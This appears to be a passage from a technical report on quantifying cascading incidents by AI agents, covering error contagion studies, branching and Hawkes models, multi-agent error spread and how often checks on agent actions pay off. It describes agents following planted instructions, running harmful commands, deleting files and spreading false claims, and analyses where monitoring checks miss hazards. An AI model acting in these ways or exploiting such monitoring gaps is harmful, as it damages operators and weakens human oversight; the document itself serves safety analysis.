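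Programs that predict failure can score well by exploiting heterogeneity, here the differences in difficulty between tasks, without detecting anything about the run in progress. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. Their measure is roughly the chance that a predictor ranks a failed run as riskier than a successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, an agent might attempt two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate would score 0.90 across all 20 runs, but exactly 0.5 within either task. On 80,036 coding runs, a predictor of this kind scored 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks.

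They then tested predictors that use signals from the run itself, such as error messages and repetition. For three Llama-3 models, the score within tasks rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. For a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 throughout, over 67,074 runs. Across 17 models in another collection, the signal was weaker for more capable models. This is evidence against strong contagion of task errors, at least in better models, because if early errors caused more errors, failure should have become easier to predict. The evidence is indirect, however, because the outcome was whether the whole task failed, and the predictors may have missed the errors that mattered.

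Lee's own estimate is in the opposite direction. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in more than half of the successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A call to any other tool counted as a deviation. Across 35,045 pairs of consecutive calls, a deviation raised the chance of a deviation on the next call by 22.7 percentage points from a baseline of 18.1%, a hazard ratio of about 2.3. The analysis compared calls only with other calls in the same run, so neither a hard task nor a run that was worse throughout can explain the result.

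Conditions that last for a few calls can still make deviations cluster. A subtask that needs an unusual tool three times in a row produces consecutive deviations without any error. Retries also produce consecutive deviations, and Lee reports that agents retry the same tool after about 47% of errors. The effect was nearly as large in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7 points), which suggests that much of it is ordinary persistence in using a tool. The overall estimate of 22.7 points is probably around five points too low, because in short runs each deviation raises the run's own average and makes the remaining calls look better by comparison. The estimate is good evidence that deviations cluster within runs, but an operator should not use it as a trigger ratio for incidents.

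In this kind of comparison, only tasks with mixed results provide information about contagion. In the running example, where 9.5% of runs have an incident, a task would have mixed results about 26% of the time with three runs and about 63% of the time with ten.

### Planting errors

An experiment can test whether an earlier error makes later ones more likely. A log alone cannot show this, because a hard task or a slow server may have caused both. If the experimenter chooses at random which runs contain the earlier error, its presence does not depend on the task or the server.

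Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning, and almost all the models did the first step nearly perfectly. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of the answers were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

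The design isolated the effect of earlier errors in two ways. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to its running total, even if that total was already wrong. A fully correct history of the same length showed how much accuracy fell because of the conversation's length alone.

Among models that answered directly, without reasoning first, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models were no less susceptible. Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering had stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, as Sinha and colleagues noticed. Removing earlier turns also reduced the effect in models that answered directly, but telling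 them to check their own answers did not fully eliminate it.

Contagion between task errors therefore occurs in some models but not in others. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) seems to contradict the finding that some models are free of it. It reports that reasoning models, too, are less likely to get part of a long answer right when more of the earlier parts are wrong. The pattern appears in most of its tasks, although it is weaker for code. But this study observed errors instead of planting them, so difficult questions could have produced the same pattern. The errors that Sinha and colleagues planted are therefore better evidence on whether one error causes another. The studies also differ in where the earlier errors occurred, which was within a single answer in the 2026 study and in earlier turns in Sinha and colleagues' work.

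An arithmetic test can't give a trigger ratio for harmful incidents such as deleting files, because the tasks are too different. An operator could run the equivalent experiment in a sandbox, a copy of the working environment where actions have no real consequences. Lee proposes a similar method for testing interventions, which splits a run at a chosen point and continues it under different conditions. To measure contagion, the operator would copy a run just before an incident, let the incident happen in half the copies, substitute a harmless action in the rest, and count the incidents that follow. The difference between the two groups' averages is the average number of further incidents that one incident causes. This number includes incidents caused indirectly, through other incidents, which λ leaves out.

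### Safety anomalies that occur together

AgentS4D has some of the most extensive data on unsafe behavior. Zhou and colleagues sorted the evidence from each unsafe run into seven checkpoints, including judging whether a source is authorized, planning, running tools and delivering the result. Of the 4,461 unsafe runs, 4,360 (97.74%) had evidence at two or more checkpoints, which looks like a strong sign of dependence.

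That does not mean that 97.74% had two or more incidents. Under the counting rule above, an agent that reads a planted instruction, plans to follow it and runs the harmful command has caused one incident with three stages, each of which leaves evidence at a checkpoint. The figure is more relevant to how many opportunities a check has to catch an incident than to how often one incident triggers another.

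Faulty plans and faulty judgments about sources or authorization were the most closely associated pair of anomalies. They appeared together in 1,198 unsafe runs (26.9%), 1.55 times the share expected if they were unrelated. Differences between cases could produce this ratio even if the two anomalies were independent within each case. For example, if each anomaly occurred independently in 72% of runs for half the cases and in 11% of runs for the other half, the two would occur together in 26.5% of runs, about 1.54 times the share predicted from their overall rates.

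The published design can't separate these explanations. Each combination of model and agent software ran each case only once, so there are no repeated runs to compare. Every run also contained a planted attack, which is a common cause by construction. A rule-based program assigned the checkpoints and no human reviewers validated them, so Zhou and colleagues treat the frequencies as descriptive.

### Errors that agents repair

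Contagion matters less if agents soon correct their mistakes. The 95 failed runs suggest that they rarely do. In 68 of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but never fully removed the fault. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

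However, those runs were chosen because they failed. If a response had removed the fault, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Duan and colleagues included successful runs as well and found that agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors without help. The recovery rate was 54.8% for tasks on a simulated desktop and 32.8% for tasks on websites, with median recovery times of two and three steps respectively. On the desktop tasks, the rate ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results are compatible with those of the first study, which cover only errors that persisted.

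Recovering from one error may help an agent recover from later ones. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but from only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked before. Heterogeneity among error types would produce the same difference, because some types are easy to fix every time. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% when they recovered from some, which was no better than the 20.6% they completed when they recovered from none.

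If the added risk after an incident usually disappears within three actions, a hazard ratio averaged over the rest of a long run will hide it. It is better to calculate separate ratios for, say, the first three actions after the incident, the next ten, and all later ones. A ratio that starts high and falls toward 1 suggests a temporary effect, while one that stays high suggests a lasting hazard or a hard task.

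These recovery rates again describe task errors. In 92 of the 95 failed runs, no action affected a shared or outside system. Duan and colleagues count an error as recovered once the agent has removed the obstacle to its task, whatever happened in the meantime. An agent that pays the wrong supplier, notices, and then pays the right one has recovered by that definition, but the first payment is still an incident. The log should therefore record when the agent recovered and what loss had occurred by then.

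## Modelling incidents that trigger further incidents

Once traced logs or a sandbox experiment have shown that incidents cause further incidents, an expected-cost model has to count the later incidents as well as the first. A branching process does this by treating incidents as a family tree. Researchers have long used the same mathematics to study genealogy, cosmic rays and epidemics.

### Counting the descendants of one incident

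Suppose an agent deletes a shared settings file. This is an initial incident, because no earlier incident caused it. Because the file is missing, one later job charges some customers twice and another overwrites a backup. Those two incidents are the children of the deletion, and any incidents they cause are its grandchildren. The trigger ratio λ is the average number of children per incident, including the many incidents that have none.

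If λ is 0.5, an initial incident has 0.5 children on average, 0.25 grandchildren, 0.125 great-grandchildren and so on. Counting the initial incident too, the average total is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ), provided λ is below 1.

The spread around that average depends on how the number of children varies. Modelers usually assume a Poisson distribution, which fits when an incident has many chances to cause another, each with a small probability. The variance of the total is then λ/(1 − λ)³.

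| λ | Mean total | Variance | Standard deviation | Initial incidents that cause nothing further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 900 | 30 | 41% |

Raising the average number of further incidents that each incident directly triggers from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the mean cascade size by five and its variance by 225. Even at 0.9, two in five initial incidents trigger nothing further, and fewer than 2% lead to more than a hundred incidents. An operator could therefore see dozens of minor cascades without seeing the kind that dominates the cost.

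When λ is 1 or more, each generation is on average at least as large as the one before, and the sum has no limit. At exactly 1, every cascade still ends eventually, but the average size is infinite. At 1.5, about 58% of cascades would never end on their own. Only containment or a shortage of targets then limits the expected loss. If the operator contains a cascade with λ = 1.5 after five generations of descendants, the average total is about 21 incidents, compared with 171 after ten generations. Running out of targets also matters in practice. Dobson, Kim and Wierzbicki (2010), in *Testing Branching Process Estimators of Cascading Failure*, had to modify the usual estimate of λ for simulated blackouts in which the number of components capped the cascade.

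### What a check saves when incidents spread

In the running example, let p = 0.0005 now be the rate of initial incidents only, and let λ be 0.5. An unchecked run averages 0.1 initial incidents and 0.2 incidents in total, so its expected loss is $1,000 instead of $500.

Now the operator checks every action, including the later ones where triggered incidents would occur. A share 1 − d = 0.2 of initial incidents gets through. Each of those causes 0.5 further attempts, of which 0.2 get through, so the effective trigger ratio is λ(1 − d) = 0.1. The number of incidents per initial one falls from 2 to

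(1 − d)/(1 − λ(1 − d)) = 0.2/0.9 = 0.22.

The check therefore prevents 1.78 incidents for every initial one, which is worth 1.78 × 0.0005 × $5,000 = $4.44 per action. The $3 check now pays. Over a run, checking costs $600 and leaves $111 of expected loss, against $1,000 without it. In general, the saving per action is

d·p·L / [(1 − λ)(1 − λ(1 − d))],

and with the other numbers fixed it exceeds $3 once λ is above about 0.29. If the triggered incidents happen somewhere the operator can't check, such as a customer's system, the second bracket drops out and the saving is $4.00.

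The $4.44 is an average over 200 checks, and the checks partly duplicate one another. In an otherwise unchecked run, initial and triggered incidents together occur at a rate of 0.001 per action, and each leads to two in total. A single check in such a run saves 0.8 × 0.001 × 2 × $5,000 = $8. If the operator already checks the other 199 actions, the last check saves only $2.47, less than its price. Checking everything is much better than checking nothing, but checking four actions in five at random would be slightly cheaper still, at about $700 per run instead of $711. (All these figures ignore the end of the run, where an incident has few actions left in which to cause others.)

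### Counting triggered incidents twice

Most operators would estimate p by dividing all recorded incidents by all actions. That estimate already includes triggered incidents, so multiplying it by 1/(1 − λ) counts them again. The rate of initial incidents is p(1 − λ), or 0.00025 in the running example.

| With λ = 0.5 and p = 0.0005 | p counts initial incidents only | p counts every incident |
|---|---|---|
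| Initial incidents per run | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Expected loss per run, unchecked | $1,000 | $500 |
| Expected loss per run, every action checked | $111 | $56 |
| Average saving per check | $4.44 | $2.22 |
| Saving from a single check in an unchecked run | $8.00 | $4.00 |

With a complete count, checking every action saves $2.22 per check, which is less than the $3 each check costs. Contagion raises the saving by only 22 cents over the independent-action model. It could not raise it by more than 50 cents, because a check cannot save more than the total expected loss of $2.50 per action. An operator who made the double-counting error would think each check saved $4.44 and would spend $600 per run to prevent $444 of losses.

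λ still matters to an operator with a complete count. A single well-placed check can be worth its $3 even when checking everything is not. The bad runs are also worse. For the same expected loss of $500, the standard deviation of a run's loss is 1/(1 − λ) times its value under independence, so it rises from $1,580 to about $3,160 when λ is 0.5 and to $15,800 when λ is 0.9.

### Cascades in power grids

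Some of the best records of cascades come from power grids, where the loss of one transmission line makes further losses more likely. Dobson and Carreras (2010), in *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, analyzed 8,864 line outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. They grouped the outages by time alone, starting a new cascade after a gap of more than an hour and a new stage within a cascade after a gap of more than a minute. This gave 5,227 cascades, the longest with 110 stages.

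The opening stages contained 6,254 outages and later stages the other 2,610, so the average λ was 2,610/8,864, or 0.29. But λ rose with each stage, from 0.18 between the opening stage and the next to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68, before leveling off at around 0.75. A branching process with these rising values closely reproduced the observed distribution of cascade sizes.

A constant λ of 0.29 would have given the right average, about 1.4 outages for each initial one, but its estimate of long cascades would have been far too low. Over the whole decade, it implies a total of 0.03 outages ten stages after the start, whereas the utility recorded 31.

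The rise may mean that a weakened grid fails more easily, but a mixture of conditions could also produce it. Suppose λ were 0.75 for 12% of initial outages and 0.1 for the rest. The measured values would then be 0.18, 0.43, 0.68 and 0.74, although λ never changed within any cascade, because nearly all the cascades that lasted more than a few stages would be those with λ = 0.75. Conditions certainly matter, since Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, estimated that a cascade reaches ten or more stages 3.7% of the time in storms and 0.4% otherwise. But conditions probably do not explain the whole rise, because the chance that a cascade continues also rose with each stage outside storms.

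An operator of agents should respond differently to each mechanism. If damage weakens the system, stopping cascades early is especially valuable. Dobson and Carreras calculated that lowering λ at an early stage reduces large cascades more than lowering it later. If some runs are more contagious from the start, the operator should look for the conditions that make them so and add checks where those conditions occur.

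The good fit does not show that stopping one outage would have prevented the ones after it. Ren and Dobson (2008), in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, state that their model is meant only to match the number of outages in each stage, not to imply that each parent outage causes its children. Matching those numbers is enough for predicting total losses. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) argues that an approximate cascade model is better than leaving cascades out, which is reasonable advice for predicting those losses.

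### Adding time

A branching process gives the number of incidents but not when they occur, and an operator who wants to step in after the first one needs to know how long the danger lasts. A Hawkes process, also called a self-exciting process, adds the timing. Its intensity, the rate of incidents at time t, is

rate(t) = μ + Σ α·e^(−γ(t − tᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all earlier incidents, at times tᵢ. Initial incidents arrive at the background rate μ. Each incident immediately raises the rate by α, and the increase then decays at speed γ, halving every 0.69/γ units of time. The function that describes this increase and its decay is the kernel. Its integral over all later time is the average number of incidents that one incident directly causes, so

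λ = α/γ.

Very different kernels can have the same λ. With time measured in actions, λ is 0.5 for both a fast kernel with α = 0.25 and γ = 0.5 and a slow one with α = 0.005 and γ = 0.01. The added risk halves in 1.4 actions under the fast kernel and in 69 under the slow one. Extra checks on the ten actions after an incident would cover 99% of its children under the fast kernel but only 10% under the slow one. Under the slow kernel, a 200-action run would also end before about 43% of the children could occur. The operator should leave those children out of λ unless the damage outlasts the run.

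Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023), in *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, fitted this kind of model to 2,528 cyber attacks from 2021 in Hackmageddon, a public database of reported attacks. The basic version gave a background rate of 2.7 attacks per day and a λ of 0.61, with each attack's effect halving in about 11 hours. These values imply 2.7/(1 − 0.61) = 6.9 attacks per day, or about 2,528 per year, which is consistent with the data.

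They then let the publication of a software vulnerability temporarily raise the rate of attacks, as an attack does. When they included the 17,829 relevant vulnerabilities that the US National Vulnerability Database published that year, λ fell to 0.36 and the average number of attacks per initial attack fell from 2.6 to 1.6. Much of the apparent triggering between attacks was a response to shared outside events.

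The 0.36 may still be too high, because the estimate depends on which outside events the analyst includes, and there are surely others. With two shorter lists of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited, λ fell only to 0.58 and 0.56. In a simulation by Boumezoued and colleagues where the true λ was 0.71, leaving out the outside events gave an estimate of 1.04, which would mean explosive growth, while including them gave 0.69. An operator of agents could record the dates of comparable events with little effort. These might include model updates, outages and the spread of a new attack prompt.

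If outside events explain all the clustering, a Cox process is a better choice than a Hawkes process. In a Cox process, an outside condition raises and lowers the incident rate and no incident affects another, yet busy periods still follow busy periods, as *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) points out.

The exponential kernel also assumes that an incident is most likely to trigger others immediately after it happens. *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance* (Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet, 2020) reports that a kernel with a delay fitted data breaches in the United States better. Delays seem likely for agents as well, since a corrupted file does nothing until something reads it. If so, extra checks straight after an incident would come too early.

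A standard Hawkes process also does not account for targets running out. Where this matters, as when one piece of malicious code spreads through a fixed set of machines, an epidemic model that tracks how many targets are already infected may be more suitable. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) uses such a model for a specific contagion over a limited period.

### Estimating λ

With traced links, the estimate is a simple fraction:

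λ = triggered incidents ÷ all incidents.

λ is the number of triggered incidents divided by the number of all incidents, because every incident could have triggered others. Ren and Dobson had 396 outages in 226 cascades. Of these outages, 296 were initial and the other 100 were triggered, so λ was 100/396, or about 0.25. If a sandbox experiment counts all the descendants of an incident, and there are D on average, then λ = D/(1 + D).

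Small samples make this fraction too low on average, because they usually miss the rare large cascades. With Poisson children and K initial incidents, the average estimate is λ·K/(K + 1), which is 50% too low for one initial incident and 9% too low for ten. Random error is the bigger problem. The standard error is roughly √(λ(1 − λ)/K), so estimating a λ of 0.5 to within 0.1 requires about 100 initial incidents. In the running example, that requires 1,000 runs if p counts only initial incidents.

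Estimates from real data can vary more than the formula implies. Ren and Dobson drew samples of 25 cascades, about a year's worth, and their estimates of λ had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with about 0.08 from the formula. This is probably because incidents spread more readily in some cascades than in others. Resampling whole cascades gives a more realistic interval than the formula does. Precision matters most when λ is high, since a λ of 0.8 means five incidents per initial one and 0.9 means ten.

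Ren and Dobson found that estimating λ from one year of data gave the probability of a large cascade more precisely than counting large cascades over nine years. The comparison assumes that the distribution of initial outages is known and that the branching process is the right model. The ten-year study of the larger grid shows that a constant λ can describe the longest cascades badly. Dobson later allowed for the rise in λ and estimated that about 1,000 cascades are enough to put the probability of a large one within a factor of 1.5.

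Gaps in the log lower the estimate of λ. If staff miss 40% of the links, a true λ of 0.5 is estimated as 0.3, because the unlinked incidents are counted as initial ones. The estimated expected loss without checks is still right, since the total number of incidents has not changed, but the estimated value of stopping one is too low. If half of all incidents never enter the log, the estimate falls to 0.25, because a link can be seen only when both of its incidents are logged. If the log includes only the first incident of each run, the estimate is zero.

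Shared causes, such as the vulnerabilities discussed earlier, and differences in task difficulty both inflate estimates of λ. Under a branching process with Poisson children, the variance-to-mean ratio of incidents per run is 1/(1 − λ)², so an operator might estimate λ from the observed ratio. The worked log of ten runs had a ratio of 1.78, which gives an estimate of 0.25, even though the hard task accounted for all of the clustering.

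Event counts alone are a weak basis for estimating λ. Boumezoued and colleagues tried two fitting methods that used only the number of events in each two-day interval. On simulated data, both methods recovered the average attack rate but not λ, because a high background rate with little contagion can give the same average as a low background rate with a lot of contagion. The method that used exact dates recovered both the average rate and λ.

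### Errors that pass between agents

When one agent's output becomes another agent's input, an error can spread without the first agent doing anything more. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists such cascades among six main ways a group of agents can fail even when one organization controls them all. In the simplest case, λ is the number of agents that receive an output, multiplied by the chance that each adopts an error in it.

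Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, showed this multiplication with six copies of the model grok-4.3. They planted a false claim in one copy and counted how many of its direct neighbors adopted it, over 36 tasks. The average was 0.67 with two neighbors, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five, or about a third of the neighbors in each arrangement.

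That third results from the reliability figures Niu and colleagues put in the prompts, and doesn't measure how gullible the model is. The prompts stated how reliable each agent's own information and the incoming claim were, and the model followed those figures in all 420 decisions. For two agents in six, the figures made the false claim look more reliable than the agent's own information.

The experiment also shows that a cascade can run out of targets. With four or five neighbors, λ measured in the first generation was above 1. But in the 12 tasks that Niu and colleagues followed to the end, only a third of the other agents adopted the claim, because the rest had information at least as reliable.

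Adding links raises λ when every recipient gets the message at full strength. But Niu and colleagues prove that extra links don't change the early growth of an error when the sender has a fixed amount of influence to divide among recipients. A shared message board is closer to the first case, and an agent with a cap on its messages is closer to the second.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar model to the spread of a single planted error through groups of agents working together over several rounds. Across four arrangements, the fitted chance that an agent picked up the error from a connected agent in a given round ranged from 37% to 92%. The chance that an agent dropped the error was at most 2.5% per round. By the end, the error had reached between 82% and 100% of the agents. If agents almost never abandon an error, the loss depends on the number of agents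 and how soon someone intervenes, and knowing λ precisely adds little.

Final error rates suggest a smaller effect than planted errors do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that multi-agent systems have about 1.1 to 1.3 times the error rate of a single agent on whole tasks, and that systems that verify their results contain errors better. These ratios include the effect of agents correcting some of one another's mistakes, whereas a planted error shows how far one false claim can spread when nobody corrects it. Neither measure gives a trigger ratio for incidents, because an agent that adopts a false claim causes no loss until it acts on the claim, and none of these studies measured how often that happens.

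Links between incidents are hardest to trace when they cross organizations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* of failures between agents with different owners that no single owner's controls can reach. An operator's log also ends where another owner's systems begin. If an agent sends a faulty order to a supplier's agent, any further incidents happen in the supplier's systems, where the log doesn't record them, so the operator's estimate of λ will be too low.

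### When λ differs from agent to agent

A single λ is good enough if an incident directly causes roughly the same number of further incidents whichever agent it occurs at. Otherwise, the operator needs a network model, which records, for each agent, how many incidents one incident there directly causes at each other agent.

Suppose a coordinating agent sends its plan to four workers. An incident at the coordinator causes one at each worker with probability 0.4, so it has 1.6 children on average. An incident at a worker causes one at the coordinator with probability 0.2. Let C be the average total that follows from an incident at the coordinator, including that incident, and W the total for a worker. Then

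C = 1 + 1.6·W and W = 1 + 0.2·C,

which gives C = 3.8 and W = 1.8.

If each agent's output has a 0.0003 chance of an incident, counting triggered ones, a single check on the coordinator saves 0.8 × 0.0003 × 3.8 × $5,000, or about $4.60. The same check on a worker saves about $2.10. If a check costs $3, the operator should check the coordinator's output but not the workers'. Averaging λ over the five agents gives 0.48 and a saving of $2.30 for each agent, so an operator using the average would check none of them.

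The coordinator's λ of 1.6 doesn't cause runaway growth, because few incidents come back to it. A round trip from coordinator to workers and back multiplies the number of incidents by 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, or about 0.57 per step. For any network, the long-run growth factor per step is the largest eigenvalue (spectral radius) of the table of trigger ratios, and cascades can grow without limit only if it exceeds 1. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses the same boundary for unsupported claims. In a one-way pipeline the factor is zero, since no incident returns to an earlier agent, but an incident at the start can still ruin everything downstream.

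The boundary is not sharp in a small network. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever an error reached at least seven of them. At a growth factor of 0.64, 4.6% of errors became outbreaks, compared with 19.6% at a factor of 1.20. A factor of 0.9 therefore still carries some risk of an outbreak, and a factor of 1.1 doesn't make one certain.

Some evidence suggests that measuring agents one at a time can predict how the whole system behaves. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks with and without planted errors and measured how much each agent's output changed for a given change in its input. They then combined these responses along the workflow to predict the change in the final answer. Across six workflows and three language models, the predicted and measured rankings of system susceptibility had an average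 correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the result directly. An operator can use this method but not these figures, which are based on changes in text.

The same algebra works with several kinds of incident. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) uses a table of trigger ratios to link line outages, lost power supply and isolated parts of a grid. For agents, the types might be data loss, wrong payments and leaked credentials, each with its own L.

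A full table for five agents has 25 entries, and if a single λ takes around 100 initial incidents to estimate, few operators could fill the table from their logs. Grouping agents by role leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. The example above needed only two, one for each direction between the coordinator and its workers, and an operator could measure both by planting errors in a sandbox.

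## Modelling hazards that persist over several cycles

Branching and Hawkes models start from an incident, but in many runs something goes wrong well before any loss occurs. An agent might publish code containing a password that nobody uses for a week. Another agent might store a supplier's old bank details in its memory and pay the wrong account when the next invoice arrives. Such a hazard persists over several cycles, so a check has several chances to catch it. The expected cost depends on whether the operator removes the hazard before it does damage.

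### A model with three states

A Markov chain describes a system that moves between a fixed set of states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Wang and colleagues use a chain with three states. A clean run has no hazard, a contaminated run has a hazard that has not yet caused a loss, and a failed run has had an irreversible incident. The transition matrix gives the probability of moving from each state on the left to each state at the top in one cycle.

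| | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the chance that a clean run picks up a hazard, r is the chance that the agent or a check removes an existing hazard, and b is the chance that the hazard causes an incident. A failed run stays failed.

Multiplying the matrix by itself 100 times gives the probabilities after 100 cycles. With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, raising r from 0 to 0.25 raises the chance of surviving 100 cycles from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Wang and colleagues chose these parameters for illustration, and they are not measurements of any agent. The same formulas give results for other values of r:

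| r | Hazards that end in an incident, b/(r + b) | Average cycles until an incident, (q + r + b)/(q·b) | Runs that survive 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 53 | 11% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 87 | 31% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 220 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 387 | 77% |

The first small increase in r brings the largest gain for its size. Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on r, but q matters just as much once there is some recovery. Starting from r = 0.25, halving q increases the average time until an incident to 420 cycles, which is slightly longer than if r were doubled instead.

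If an incident costs L and ends the run, the expected loss over 100 cycles is 0.89·L without recovery and 0.36·L with r = 0.25. These figures leave out hazards that outlast the run, such as a password that stays exposed after the agent finishes its task. Without recovery, more than half of the runs that last 100 cycles are contaminated at the end, so the operator should add the expected loss from such hazards after the run.

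To estimate r and b, the operator needs to know the total number of cycles that runs spent contaminated. Suppose traced logs contain 60 hazards, of which 50 were removed and ten caused incidents, and these hazards lasted 200 cycles in total. Then r is 50/200 = 0.25 and b is 10/200 = 0.05. An operator who looked only at the ten incidents would find an average delay of about 3.3 cycles and might set b at 1/3.3, or about 0.3. This estimate is six times too high because most hazards that would have taken longer to cause an incident were removed first.

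Detecting a hazard counts toward r only if the response removes it. No response fully did so in the 95 failed runs discussed earlier. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of those runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, had more success by returning flagged runs to the last step that gathered facts, which recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for a control that only resampled. For such an agent, r would be a little under half the detection rate.

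### How the delay sets the window for inspection

Maintenance researchers have studied the same problem in machines using delay-time models, in which a defect appears and then becomes a failure after a random delay. An inspection can prevent the failure only if it takes place during the delay. Wang's *Delay Time Modelling* traces the idea to a 1976 paper by Christer on buildings. Christer and Waller extended it to industrial plant in *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (1984).

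The delay starts when an inspection could first be expected to reveal the defect, so its length depends on the inspector. Wang's example is a car whose exhaust falls off because a bracket has corroded. The driver, who never looks under the car, gets almost no warning, but a mechanic could have seen the corrosion weeks or months earlier. Similarly, a published password has a long delay for a program that scans the code and none for a reviewer who sees only the agent's payments.

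Suppose hazards appear at a steady rate of q per cycle, and a perfect inspection takes place every T cycles. A hazard that appears t cycles before the next inspection causes an incident first if its delay is shorter than t. If F(t) is the share of delays shorter than t, the expected number of incidents between inspections is

q·∫₀ᵀ F(t) dt.

The share of hazards caught before they cause an incident depends on how the delays are distributed, not just on their average. If every delay is exactly 20 cycles, an inspection every 20 cycles catches every hazard. If delays average 20 cycles but follow an exponential distribution, as a constant b implies, about 37% of hazards cause an incident before the next inspection.

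Wang describes a hospital that inspected its infusion pumps every six months. For one type of pump, the fitted model gave an average delay of about 57 days between a defect becoming detectable and the pump failing. If defects appear at a steady rate, perfect inspections every six months would catch about 30% of them before they cause a failure, and monthly inspections would catch about 78%. The best interval in the model was roughly a month, although Wang warns that this result depended on a rough estimate of what a failure costs. Wang also reports that none of the case studies supported the assumption of perfect inspection, and gives a version of the model in which each inspection finds a defect with a fixed probability.

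Estimating delays is difficult because nobody sees the defect appear. Christer and Waller had technicians estimate, at each failure, how long ago an inspection could have found the defect. When an inspection did find one, they also estimated how much longer it could have been left. Agent logs make the first estimate easier, since a reviewer can often find the cycle in which the false belief or exposed password first appeared. For the second, the operator can copy the run into a sandbox, leave the hazard in place and see when it causes harm.

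The three-state model needs this kind of data too. Choi, in *Semi-Markov and delay time models of maintenance*, points out that many published inspection models have the states "operating", "operating but fault present" and "failed", and that most are presented without discussing how well they fit data. Agent models with the same three states could easily have the same problem. *Modelling maintenance practice of production plant* is one of the better precedents. It estimated both the arrival of faults and their delays from a copper manufacturer's maintenance records, then tested the fit.

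### Several chances to catch one hazard

The baseline rule gives a check one chance to stop an incident. When a hazard persists, the check gets another chance in every cycle until harm occurs. Suppose the check runs at the start of each cycle and catches the hazard with probability d. If it misses, the hazard causes harm with probability b, and otherwise the next cycle begins in the same position. The chance P of catching the hazard in time therefore satisfies

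P = d + (1 − d)(1 − b)·P, which gives P = d/(d + b − d·b).

If a check detects a hazard with probability d = 0.3 on each attempt, and a hazard still present does damage with probability b = 0.05 per cycle, the probability P of catching it before it does damage is about 90%, even though the check misses 70% of hazards on any one attempt. If harm can occur before the first check, P falls to 85%. If instead the check comes first but half of all detections fail to remove the hazard, the effective d is 0.15 and P is 78%.

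The running example can be adapted by letting hazards, rather than incidents, appear with probability 0.0005 per action. Each hazard eventually costs $5,000 if nobody removes it. An operator who counted only one chance per hazard would value the check at 0.3 × 0.0005 × $5,000 = $0.75 per action. With repeated chances, it is worth $2.24, more than the $2.00 that the original check saves by catching 80% of incidents on a single attempt. (Both figures ignore hazards that appear too late in the run to do harm.)

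The formula assumes that attempts are independent. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same file, so if it misses a hazard once, it will miss it in every later cycle until the file changes. With d = 0.3, such a rule catches only 30% of hazards however often it runs. A language model may give different verdicts on different attempts, but it can still miss the same kind of hazard repeatedly.

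Suppose 40% of hazards are invisible to the check, and it catches each of the others half the time. The average d is still 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, but the chance of catching a hazard in time is now

0.6 × 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05 − 0.025) = 57%.

The share of hazards that end in an incident rises from about 10% to 43%, and the value of the check falls to $1.43 per action. Running the check more often can't raise the share that end without an incident from 57% to more than 60%, because the check can't detect the remaining hazards.

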